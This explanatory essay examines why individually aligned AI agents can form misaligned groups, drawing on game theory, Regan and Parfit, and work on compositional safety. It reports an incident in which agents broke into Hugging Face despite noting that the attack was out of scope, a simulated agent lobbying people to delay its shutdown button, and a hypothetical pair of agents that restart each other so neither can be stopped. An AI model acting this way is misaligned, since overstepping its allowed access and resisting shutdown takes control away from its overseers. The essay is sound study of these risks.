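# Aligning groups of AI agents versus aligning each agent

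## What it means for an agent, and for a group of agents, to be aligned

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Most of its methods deal with one system at a time. A developer trains a model, tests how it treats a single user, and corrects it where it falls short. But AI systems increasingly work alongside one another. Some divide a job between them, while others act for different people and have to share a budget, a road or a market. Whether a group of well-behaved systems is itself well behaved is an open question, and answering it requires defining "well behaved", first for one system and then for several.

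### Agents, principals and multi-agent systems

An agent is an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve its goals, according to the textbook definition repeated in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). Most of the agents relevant here are large language models (programs that learn to read and write language from huge amounts of text) that someone has given tools, such as a web browser, and a task that takes several steps. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

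Two copies of one model count as two agents if they work from different contexts. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, run teams of nine agents on a single model, with one project manager and eight programmers. Each has its own role, tools and conversation. None can read another's reasoning, so they can share information only through messages or files in a shared folder, and a programmer may never learn what another agent found out.

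A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sells a research tool whose agents are designed to work together. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's question, then creates other agents that search in parallel. The whole team acts for one principal. Agents can also interact in a market without being designed as a team. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how, from 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts fuel prices based on past prices, the weather and the competition. These programs are far simpler than a language model, but each served its own station, and the programs could react to one another's prices.

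### Aligned with what?

An agent is individually aligned when its conduct, taken by itself, meets a stated standard. The standard must be stated because people who agree that an assistant should be aligned often mean different things by "aligned". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 list of what an AI system might be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values.

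An agent can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a storm is on its way and a man tells his shopping agent to buy all the water it can get. An agent that empties the local shop has followed the instruction, but if he wanted enough for a week and now has four hundred bottles, it has probably missed his intention. A behaviour specification, meaning a developer's published statement of how its model should behave (such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude), might require the agent to check with him before placing such an order. The order looks even worse when judged by welfare, meaning how people fare as a result, because it leaves the neighbours with nothing to drink.

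Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" in what they call a thin sense, meaning that the system acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. They note that earlier authors, and some current ones, prefer a thick sense in which the system must also do what is good or beneficial. This difference in definition probably explains a fair amount of the disagreement about whether aligned agents are enough, since an agent must take others into account to meet the thick standard but not the thin one.

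An agent can also be judged either against a target fixed beforehand or by how things turned out. Großmann argues for the former. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might well have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to some severe harm, a test based only on consequences would reclassify it as misaligned decades afterwards. Negligence law, he points out, asks what a person could have known at the time. Without a rule like this, "misaligned" comes to mean little more than "it went badly". This is a greater problem for groups, where bad joint outcomes are easy to find but it is often hard to identify an agent at fault.

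### Four standards for a group

A group of agents is aligned when its joint conduct, or the outcome of that conduct, meets a standard stated for the group. It is useful to distinguish four possible standards.

By the simplest standard, a team run by one principal is aligned when it does what that principal wanted. This is presumably what most buyers measure, but it doesn't always settle whether a team is aligned. Srinivasan and colleagues ask their teams to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Among the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so reaching 95% means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone averages $1,080 per patient across all 100, before any costs for the other 73. The team has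 to give up one of the two goals, and the owner has not said which. When the agents have different principals, there is no single owner to consult. Carichon and colleagues describe agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm that must deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go by need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to keep its own costs down.

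A second candidate definition judges the team's joint output against the behaviour specification that a developer wrote for one model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, do this with AI organizations, which they define as agents with different roles that communicate and work toward one common goal. Some of these organizations play a consulting firm, and the researchers grade the firm's final proposal from 1 to 7 on each of eight components adapted from Claude's constitution. They specify that this measures adherence to a published specification, not whether the conduct is ethical in any broader sense. This approach makes it possible to compare a single agent and a team by the same standard. However, a document about how one model should behave may offer little guidance on twenty small orders that do harm only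 when added up.

Another standard for alignment is the welfare of everyone affected. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call this the planner perspective, because it is how a social planner would look at a whole population. They contrast it with the individual perspective of someone who wants one agent to do well among others. Carichon and colleagues' "holistic alignment" is similar. It requires agents to complete their tasks together without compromising the plurality of their users' values or humanity's well-being. Somebody still has to decide whose welfare counts and how to add it up, and Carichon and colleagues concede that an optimal solution may not always exist.

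The last of the four is compliance with law. Shen and colleagues based their ten consulting tasks on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one task, a regional bank wants a larger market presence and better margins. The lender Countrywide Financial once pursued these goals through discriminatory lending, and paid a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars. People can read the law in advance, which partly answers Großmann's complaint about hindsight. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cases reflect an agency's resources and the politics of the day as well as the severity of the harm. Hammond and colleagues add that existing statutes may not cover some forms of collusion between AI systems.

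The storm example shows how far the verdicts can differ. Suppose the shop has sixty packs of water and the town has sixty households. Twenty households own shopping agents and have told them to buy plenty of water. Within a minute, each agent orders three packs, leaving none for the other forty households. In a second version, the only difference is that all twenty agents belong to a reseller who plans to resell the water at a markup.

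| Standard | Twenty households, one agent each | One reseller with twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's goal | No common owner, but all twenty principals got what they asked for | Met in full |
| Behaviour specification, applied to the joint output | Unclear: every single order looks ordinary | Arguably missed: together the orders corner a necessity before a storm |
| Welfare of everyone affected | Missed: forty households have no water | Missed: forty households pay the markup or go without |
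| Law | Met, unless a rationing rule applies | Depends on local rules about price gouging |

The example is invented, but it is close to one that Hammond and colleagues mention, in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. They call the stakes very low, which is true if only one diner does this on one evening.

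Some experimenters use none of the four standards and instead compare the group with a baseline. Srinivasan and colleagues use the behavior of the same model working alone as the target. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and colleagues (2026) let a population of agents choose between two opinions. They call the group collectively misaligned when it ends up favoring the opinion opposite to the one it drifts toward from an even split. This definition depends neither on whether the group harms anybody nor on whether anybody would defend its default opinion. Großmann, who relies on several of these experiments, grants that they use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A finding that a group "was misaligned" therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard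 was used.

### Payoffs, Nash equilibrium and Pareto improvement

Calling the empty shop a failure assumes that the agents could have done better. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, provides the concepts for checking this. In a simplified version, the town has two households, A and B, and the shop has four packs. Each household's agent can order two packs normally, or pay for priority delivery and try to get all four. If only one agent pays, its household gets three packs and the other gets one. If both pay, each household still gets two packs, so the fees are wasted.

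A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent or, here, for the agent's principal. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B orders two packs | B tries for everything |
|---|---|---|
| A orders two packs | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A tries for everything | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B orders two packs, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by trying for everything. If B tries for everything, A gets 1 by ordering two packs and 2 by trying for everything. A does better by trying for everything in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 2. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

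A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 2, 2 to 3, 3 is one, since both households gain. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement is possible. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. This situation is a social dilemma even though both agents have served their principals faultlessly.

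An outcome can be on the Pareto frontier and still do badly on welfare. The cell with payoffs 4 and 1 is also on the frontier, because any move away from it would leave A worse off, but B's household gets only one pack and the total is 5 when it could have been 6.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems first by whether people want the agents to cooperate, and then by how much the agents' objectives overlap.

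When cooperation is desirable and the agents have the same objective, the failure is miscoordination. Agents have the same objective if they win or lose a prize as a team, but not if each wants the prize for itself. Game theorists call the first case a common-payoff game. Driving is the usual example. Everyone is safe if all drive on the left or all drive on the right, and both are Nash equilibria, but a driver who picks the wrong side crashes.

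When objectives only partly overlap, the failure is conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome off the Pareto frontier. This includes wars and lawsuits. It also includes the 2, 2 cell in the water table, even though no fighting occurs there, but not the lopsided cells. Fully opposed objectives leave no room for a failure to cooperate, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Such cases are rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of games with two players and two choices each. It contains 144 distinct games when only the ranking of payoffs counts, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest.

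Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted, as when sellers keep prices up at their customers' expense. Human collusion usually involves secrecy and intent, but Hammond and colleagues do not require either for AI systems, since it may be hard to attribute intent to a trading algorithm.

They expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' objectives, and a more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively. Finding a cure is also difficult because the skill that would take two shopping agents from 2, 2 to 3, 3 is much the same skill that lets two sellers hold a price.

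The scheme doesn't clearly cover a team that shares a goal, coordinates smoothly and reaches the goal by recommending something its model's specification forbids. The team hasn't miscoordinated, and its members have no conflict. Hammond and colleagues broaden collusion to include agents that are "jointly misaligned", which technically fits this team even if no member was pursuing anything improper.

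Beneath the three failures they put seven risk factors, which can lead to any of them:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, and may have reason to keep it that way.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable behaviour.
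- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents miss joint gains because they cannot make believable promises, or use commitments to threaten.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or capabilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack.

The list's compilers stress that it is not exhaustive and that its items overlap. For example, a conflict might start from private information, escalate through a feedback loop, and then persist because neither side can trust the other.

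### Cooperative AI, and why the question became practical

Computer scientists have simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s, but the field named cooperative AI dates from around 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote its agenda for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They thought AI researchers had spent too much effort on games that one side wins and the other loses, such as chess, go and two-player poker. A count of citations gave this view some support. About 10 to 15% of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They called for work on four things that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions,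 which are rules and roles that shape what agents do to one another.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished cooperative AI from alignment. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, with a human principal above a machine. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems among several principals whose preferences all count. It takes those preferences as given, so it begins roughly where individual alignment ends.

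For some years this was mostly a matter of theory and toy environments. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the work of Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, in *New Report* (2025), it acknowledged that most of the dynamics the work described had not yet emerged. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised for people with expertise in multi-agent systems. By November 2026, products had begun to raise the question in practice. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) cite a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart, and office chat channels where agents from different companies work beside the staff. They write that it is unclear how agents in such settings should act for the group as a whole. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging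 multiagent systems* (2026) forecasts that agents may come to deal with one another more often than people deal with each other or with agents, possibly before anyone understands what makes such dealings go well.

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Großmann quotes from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates such models. One agent had noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them.

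Tests of single agents do little to predict this. Srinivasan and colleagues compared five Anthropic models, each as a single agent and as a team. Mythos Preview, the most capable, had the largest drop in safety from agent to team on one task and the smallest on another.

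## Why aligned members need not make an aligned group

Some properties pass from the members of a group to the group itself, and others do not. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives an example of each. If every member of a group is old, the group cannot be young. But people who are each weak may be strong together. Old age composes, then, and weakness doesn't. The argument that alignment doesn't compose either has three premises and a conclusion:

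1. Whether an agent is individually aligned depends on its own conduct, given what it knew when it acted.
2. Whether a group is aligned depends on what its members do in combination.
3. Some combinations of individually acceptable acts miss the group's standard.
4. So a group can miss its standard even though every member is individually aligned.

The conclusion is only that aligned members can form a misaligned group. One sound example is enough to prove this, but invented examples cannot show how often it happens in real groups.

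The words "given what it knew" are included because, following Großmann, agents should not be judged by results alone. A case that Parfit discusses supports this. Floodwater is rising around ten trapped miners, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing a second gate does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine wherever they are. An agent ought to close the third gate, although anyone who knew where the miners were could have saved all ten. In Parfit's terms, the choice is objectively wrong, meaning wrong given all the facts, but subjectively right, meaning right given what the agent had reason to believe, so it would be odd to call the agent misaligned for making it.

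Under some standards, aligned members do guarantee an aligned group. If people ask only that no member lies, for example, then honest members are enough. But the four group standards in the previous section concern something the members produce jointly, such as a finished proposal or the distribution of water in a town.

The remaining claim, that acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable result, matters most to the argument. Its plausibility depends on how strictly we define "acceptable".

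### From serving one principal to serving everyone

In the least demanding sense of alignment, roughly what Hammond and colleagues call the thin sense, an agent serves only its principal. Groups of such agents fail easily, as when the two shopping agents both paid for priority delivery and gained nothing by it.

An agent aligned to a stricter standard also follows norms, such as the law and its developer's behaviour specification. This prevents many failures, but norms usually regulate one act at a time. Suppose a hospital's agent publishes a table of patients' ages, postcodes and illnesses, without names, and the town council's agent publishes a list of residents' names, ages and postcodes. The privacy rules permit both. But if only one 83-year-old lives in a certain postcode, anyone with both documents can learn her illness. A new norm could forbid the hospital to publish ages and postcodes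 together, but whoever writes it would have to think of the council's list. A general norm against publishing anything that could be combined with something else would forbid nearly all publishing.

A group of agents can fail even when every member is trying to achieve the same thing, the best result for everyone affected. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) gives an example. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. Each cell of the table has only one number because it gives the value of the outcome for the world as a whole.

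| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Both agents follow act-utilitarianism, under which an act is right if no other act available to the agent would have had better consequences. Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so Whiff was right not to push. The same is true of Poof. Each did the best it could given what the other did, but the outcome is worth 4 less than the best possible one. Two agents that each maintain half of a program could be in a similar situation if a new file format is better than the old one but everything breaks when only one half switches.

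Regan assesses the agents in this example by the actual consequences of their acts, whatever they believed. The example therefore doesn't depend on ignorance, and the argument still works for someone who rejects the words "given what it knew". He does not think such cases are rare, and finds the same structure in taxpaying, voting and saving resources during a shortage.

Parfit pictures these cases as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground, which helps to show which of them a well-meaning agent can fix. Regan's pair are on a lower peak, where any step that one agent takes alone leads down. On a simple slope, each agent can climb by itself, and the group falls short only if some member does. Pollution can be like this. If every car's exhaust makes the air slightly worse for a great many people, an agent that adds up small effects will repair its filter without waiting for the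 others. In a flat valley, one agent's change makes no difference, but a change by several would help. Agents lose nothing by trying there, so those that care about everyone have a reason to try. Better individual alignment therefore helps a lot on slopes and probably somewhat in valleys, but on a lower peak it can keep the agents where they are.

### Would a truly aligned agent have foreseen this?

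One reply is that an agent stuck on a lower peak was never fully aligned, because a truly aligned agent would foresee how its choice combines with the choices of others. If this is right, the disagreement over whether aligned agents can make a misaligned group is only about the word "aligned". Regan discusses versions of this reply for much of a chapter.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that two rational agents who knew of each other's goodwill would both choose the acts that lead to the best outcome. Regan grants that in some sense Whiff and Poof obviously should both push. But their principle doesn't make this obvious, because they both also satisfy it when neither pushes. Foresight doesn't change this, because if Whiff correctly foresees that Poof won't push, Whiff ought not to push either.

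Another suggestion is that the two agents should do the same thing because they are in identical positions, and that pushing is the best thing for both to do. Regan answers with a different table, in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Here, agents who do the same thing can get at most 3, although they could get 4 if only one pushed.

If Whiff and Poof each treat the other's choice as a coin toss, Regan shows that they reach the best outcome only by luck. In the original example, pushing is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average and not pushing is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, so both push and get 10. Regan then changes one number, making the outcome worth 5 when Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so it pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so it doesn't. They end up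 with 5, which is less than the 6 they would have got if neither had pushed.

Whiff might also reason that Poof always does the right thing, so if Whiff pushes, Poof will too. This assumes that Whiff's choice would bring about Poof's, but Whiff knows only that Poof will do what is right given whatever Whiff actually does. If both reasoned this way, each choice would have to determine the other. Two copies of one model might come closer to this than two people, since they may reason alike, but different contexts can still lead them to different choices.

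Regan argues that even a promise need not help. If both agents break an agreement to push, each has still done the best it could given what the other did. This is correct about the principle, but it seems weak as a prediction, because most agents who have just agreed to push will expect each other to push.

Parfit argues that people deciding what to do should aim at what is subjectively right. Each of two informed agents should predict that the other will go for the single best outcome because it stands out, so each should push. This reasoning fails, he says, when no option stands out or when different options stand out to different agents. It also fails if a credible joker has told each agent that the other won't push, since both then have good reason to settle for the outcome worth 6.

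The objection is partly right. Good sense and shared knowledge would get most pairs of well-meaning agents out of Regan's example. One could also call an agent "aligned" only if it will do its part in whatever joint action is best. Well-informed agents that met this definition would make aligned groups almost by definition. However, testing an agent alone could not show whether it met the definition, because its part depends on who else is present and what they are going to do. A developer whose agents had each passed individual tests would still need to learn how the group behaves. Agents also need the relevant information. The hospital's agent, however well-meaning, could not take account of a list it had never heard of.

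### Regan's co-operative remedy

Regan wanted a theory to be adaptable, meaning that the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best outcome possible given what everybody else does. Act-utilitarianism fails this test when both agents follow it. The rule "always push" yields 10 when both agents follow it, but it fails the test when only one does, because the outcome is then 0.

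Under his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent starts out ready to do its part in a joint effort. It works out which other agents are also willing and understand the situation, and how the remaining agents will behave. Then it identifies the best plan for the willing agents, given what the rest will do, and carries out its own share. If Whiff and Poof both do this correctly, both push. If Poof isn't willing and doesn't push, Whiff doesn't push either, which avoids the outcome worth 0.

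The theory covers how agents decide as well as what they do, which matters because Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can be adaptable. Suppose the rule were only to do whatever act the co-operative procedure would select. Two selfish agents who don't push would both satisfy it, since the procedure selects not pushing for anyone facing a selfish partner. A behaviour specification that only listed which acts to perform would have the same limitation. This is less serious than it sounds, because most group standards require much less than the best possible outcome.

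One problem with the remedy is that to count as a co-operator, an agent must correctly identify the other co-operators, who must correctly identify it, and so on. Regan constructs a version that needs only finitely many steps, but Parfit still considers the theory a partial failure because it can't fully explain how the agents manage to co-operate. AI agents face this difficulty in practice, since their only evidence may be a message in which another agent claims to be willing to co-operate.

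Regan himself raises a problem that he calls incurable. In his example, a mad telepath will blow up the department store Macy's if Whiff uses the co-operative procedure. Whiff could first use the procedure to decide whether to use it, but the telepath might object to that too. In more ordinary cases, working out who is co-operating may take more time than the gain is worth. Regan replies that any theory can run into such trouble in practice and that serious cases are rare. He also admits that if two plans are equally good, willing agents may still pick different ones.

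Parfit thought Regan's remedy unnecessary. He would leave act-utilitarianism as it is for single acts and add that we act rightly as a group only if we produce the best outcome that we could have produced together. When neither agent pushes, each acts rightly but they act wrongly together. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, and no blame for the group beyond what its members deserve. Whether a group can be an agent in its own right is a separate question. He still accepts that what is true of each agent need not be true of all of them together, and the argument about alignment depends only on that point.

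### Safe agents that are dangerous together

Regan's agents know everything relevant and still do badly. The hospital and the council have a different problem, because each holds one half of something harmful. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a theorem about cases like theirs. The paper represents an agent as a set of capabilities, together with rules about which capabilities make others available. A rule may require several capabilities at once. An agent is safe if it cannot reach any forbidden capability, however many times it applies the rules.

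The proof uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent that has only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, because the rule requires both. A pair of agents that has both can reach f. In the hospital example, u₁ is the table of illnesses, u₂ is the list of residents and f is the ability to tell who has which illness.

The failure cannot arise if every rule needs only one capability, because one of the two could then reach alone anything the pair can reach. Safety checks that map which single capability leads to which other therefore leave out the rules that cause the failure. Spera proposes listing the minimal unsafe sets instead, which are the sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden but would no longer do so if any one capability were missing. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one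 of these sets. Making the list can take very long in the worst case, but checking a new group against a finished list is quick.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new, and that security researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions let people do things that no single permission allows. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents. Of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. The structure therefore looks common, but the figure doesn't measure how often it is dangerous, because most such steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods. The proof is only three lines long, so this commercial interest is no reason to doubt it,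 but the method's usefulness should be tested with independent evidence.

The theorem leaves out values and judgment. It would count a locksmith and a postman who knows when everyone is on holiday as an unsafe pair, although neither would burgle a house. The model cannot represent an agent that could contribute its half but refuses. It also cannot represent a supervisor, because adding an agent can only expand what the group is able to reach. Spera concludes that better design of the components cannot repair the failure, but that follows only if design means the choice of capabilities. A component that checks what its output is for might repair the failure quite often, though not when it has no way of finding out. The theorem also doesn't cover Regan's pair, since they need no forbidden capability to end up with 6.

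Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a related conclusion with a model that does include behaviour. Their agent is a language model connected to a computer. It reads its context, asks the computer to run a program, adds the output to its context and repeats. The agent is unsafe on an input if it ever requests a dangerous program. A program counts as dangerous if it does the same thing as a known dangerous one, even if its code is different. Most of their results concern single agents. They prove that no general procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will request such a program. If memory and running time are limited, a procedure exists, but it is impractically slow in the worst case.

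Franco and Gershenson add that agents proven safe individually can still behave unsafely as a group. This problem remains even when each agent is simple enough to verify. The definitions suggest a possible reason. An agent is safe or unsafe on a particular input, and in a group, part of each agent's input comes from the others. Like Spera, Franco and Gershenson take the list of dangerous things as given. They describe danger as more an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one, and note that a program that harms Bob but not Alice may look safe to Alice.

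### Agents that each accept correction

A developer who can't guarantee that a group of agents will behave well may still hope to be able to stop it. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't work to prevent them. Obeying a stop button is not enough. In a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent running a factory responds correctly when people press its button, but it also spends effort lobbying them to delay pressing it. When the lobbying has no effect, people press the button after six steps. At the highest levels of lobbying power, the simulation records no press.

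Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond report that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. In a hypothetical example of how this might happen, a bank has two agents that process payments, each with its own stop button. The bank has told each agent to restart the other after a crash, but neither can tell a crash from a deliberate stop. When an operator stops either agent, the other restarts it. Neither agent resists its own button or tries to persuade anyone not to press it, but pressing one button at a time never stops the payments. A single switch for both agents would solve the problem, but somebody has to realise that the bank needs one. If the agents belonged to different firms, perhaps nobody would have the authority to use it.

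Sharing information might also weaken oversight. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models an agent that doesn't know which of two games it is playing and can ask a human what to do. The agent typically has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain, although it never has a reason to ask a human who always gives the worst instruction. If agents reassure one another until each feels certain, each might lose its reason to ask, even when what they told one another was false. This is speculation that would need testing with real groups, and the model doesn't show that groups escape oversight.

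### Good groups with partisan members

An aligned group also need not have aligned members, since a group can serve the public even when its members aren't trying to. In many courts, each advocate argues for one client and leaves the other side to find the weak points in the case. A judge who hears both may reach a fairer verdict than one who relies on a single investigator. Sellers in a market would generally like to charge more, but each loses customers if a rival charges less, so competition can keep prices low.

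Courts and markets both depend on conditions that often don't hold. If one side in a case can afford a much better advocate, its money may decide the verdict, and if sellers agree on a price, buyers lose the protection of competition. Where the conditions do hold, the rules produce good results that the members' motives alone would not. This is encouraging for developers, because building a good court may be easier than making every advocate impartial.

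On Regan's analysis, when a group achieves the best outcome it can, no member could have improved that outcome by acting differently, so each member acted rightly by the act-utilitarian standard, whatever the motive. An advocate who aims only to win would therefore do what is best for the public in an ideal court. Its acts would be aligned with the public even though its aims are not. This difference matters when the agent moves to another setting, because the same one-sided argument would mislead a person who hears no opposing advocate.

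## Agents that share a goal and still fail to coordinate

Regan's two button-pushers want exactly the same outcome but can still get stuck with a payoff of 6 when they could have had 10. People rarely share a goal so completely. Even two teammates who both want to win a match may each hope to score the winning point, as Hammond and colleagues point out. AI agents can share a goal exactly, because one principal can give them all the same instruction. Common-payoff games therefore describe many AI teams quite well, and selfishness can't explain why such a team fails.

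### Several equilibria

The best outcome in a common-payoff game is always a Nash equilibrium, since no agent can improve on it by changing its own choice. But worse outcomes can also be equilibria, and training may stop at one of them. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that when identical agents improve a shared strategy in small steps until no small step helps, they end up at a Nash equilibrium. If that strategy is poor, even a drastic change by one agent alone can't improve the team's result.

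Agents can also fail when two equilibria are equally good. Hammond and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on the driving rules of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times. Copies without the extra training failed twice. The experimenters deliberately gave the copies conflicting rules, so the results don't predict how often real cars would block an ambulance. But the results show that agents can fail simply because their rules differ, even when either rule would work if everyone followed it.

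Agents that share a goal can normally coordinate by talking. One agent can announce what it will do, and the others can plan around it. The agent has no reason to lie, since they all want the same thing. But agents sometimes have no time or channel to talk, so each has to guess what the others will do.

### How sure an agent must be

The stag hunt is a game about how confident a player must be in such a guess. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. They catch a stag only if both hunt it, and each then gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A's payoff is again listed first.

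| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Let p be the probability A assigns to B hunting stag. Hunting stag then gives A an average payoff of 4p, and hunting hare gives 3. Stag is the better choice for A only when 4p > 3, which means A must be more than 75% sure that B will hunt stag.

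This isn't quite a common-payoff game, because a hunter left alone with the stag gets nothing while the other still gets 3. Suppose instead that both hunt for one household and care only about the total catch. The total is 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does and 6 if neither does. A's two options are now worth:

- Stag: 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p
- Hare: 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p

Hunting stag is better when 8p > 3, so A needs to be only a little more than 37.5% sure that B will hunt stag. Sharing a goal halves the confidence that cooperation requires, but it doesn't remove the worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will hunt hare, A serves the household best by hunting hare too.

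Larger teams need more confidence in each member. If it takes ten hunters to catch a stag worth 40, then by the same calculation each should join when the chance of all nine others joining is above 3/40, or 7.5%. If the others decide independently, reaching even that chance requires each of them to be about 75% likely to join, because 0.75⁹ is roughly 0.075.

When two copies of one model play a stag hunt, whatever leads one to choose stag will probably lead the other to choose it too, so each has reason to rely on the other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with thirteen models. They told each model that it was playing with a copy of itself, and the two chose simultaneously, with no messages or history of earlier rounds. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 meant reaching the best joint outcome. In the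 stag hunt, even the fairly small models Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

### Copies that need to differ

The same likeness makes coordination harder when agents must do different things. Suppose two copies of an agent have to split two jobs, and neither can see what the other picks. If they have the same information, they have the same probability q of taking the first job. They succeed with probability 2q(1 − q), the chance that they take different jobs. This is never more than ½, and it is 0 if the copies don't randomise. If they had to pick the same job, they could succeed every time.

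*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the best possible chance that N copies choosing independently among K jobs all pick different ones: (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). For four agents and four jobs, this is ¾ × ½ × ¼, or about 9%.

Yuan and colleagues found the same weakness in a task with several steps. Two copies of the same agent had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and in the other only if both did. With randomness switched off, the agents never completed the version in which they had to differ, because after every collision both changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower didn't help. Adding randomness led them to pick different balls on some steps, but made them worse at the version in which they had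 to match. When asked to predict each other's choices, the agents were right more than 90% of the time in the matching version and only about 30% of the time in the other.

Sinishaw and colleagues saw a similar reversal. In games that reward players for making different choices, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible score. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored much higher, but the experimenters couldn't tell whether this was because of the models themselves or how the companies run them.

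One solution is to let the agents exchange random numbers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random string and the agents then take jobs in the order of their strings. Another is to give each agent a label and a way of using it. Yuan and colleagues instructed each agent to work out whether a ball needed one agent or both, and then to derive a division of the work from its role. In their test environment, these agents had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. The copies still reasoned alike, but they now arrived at a shared plan that gave each one a different part.

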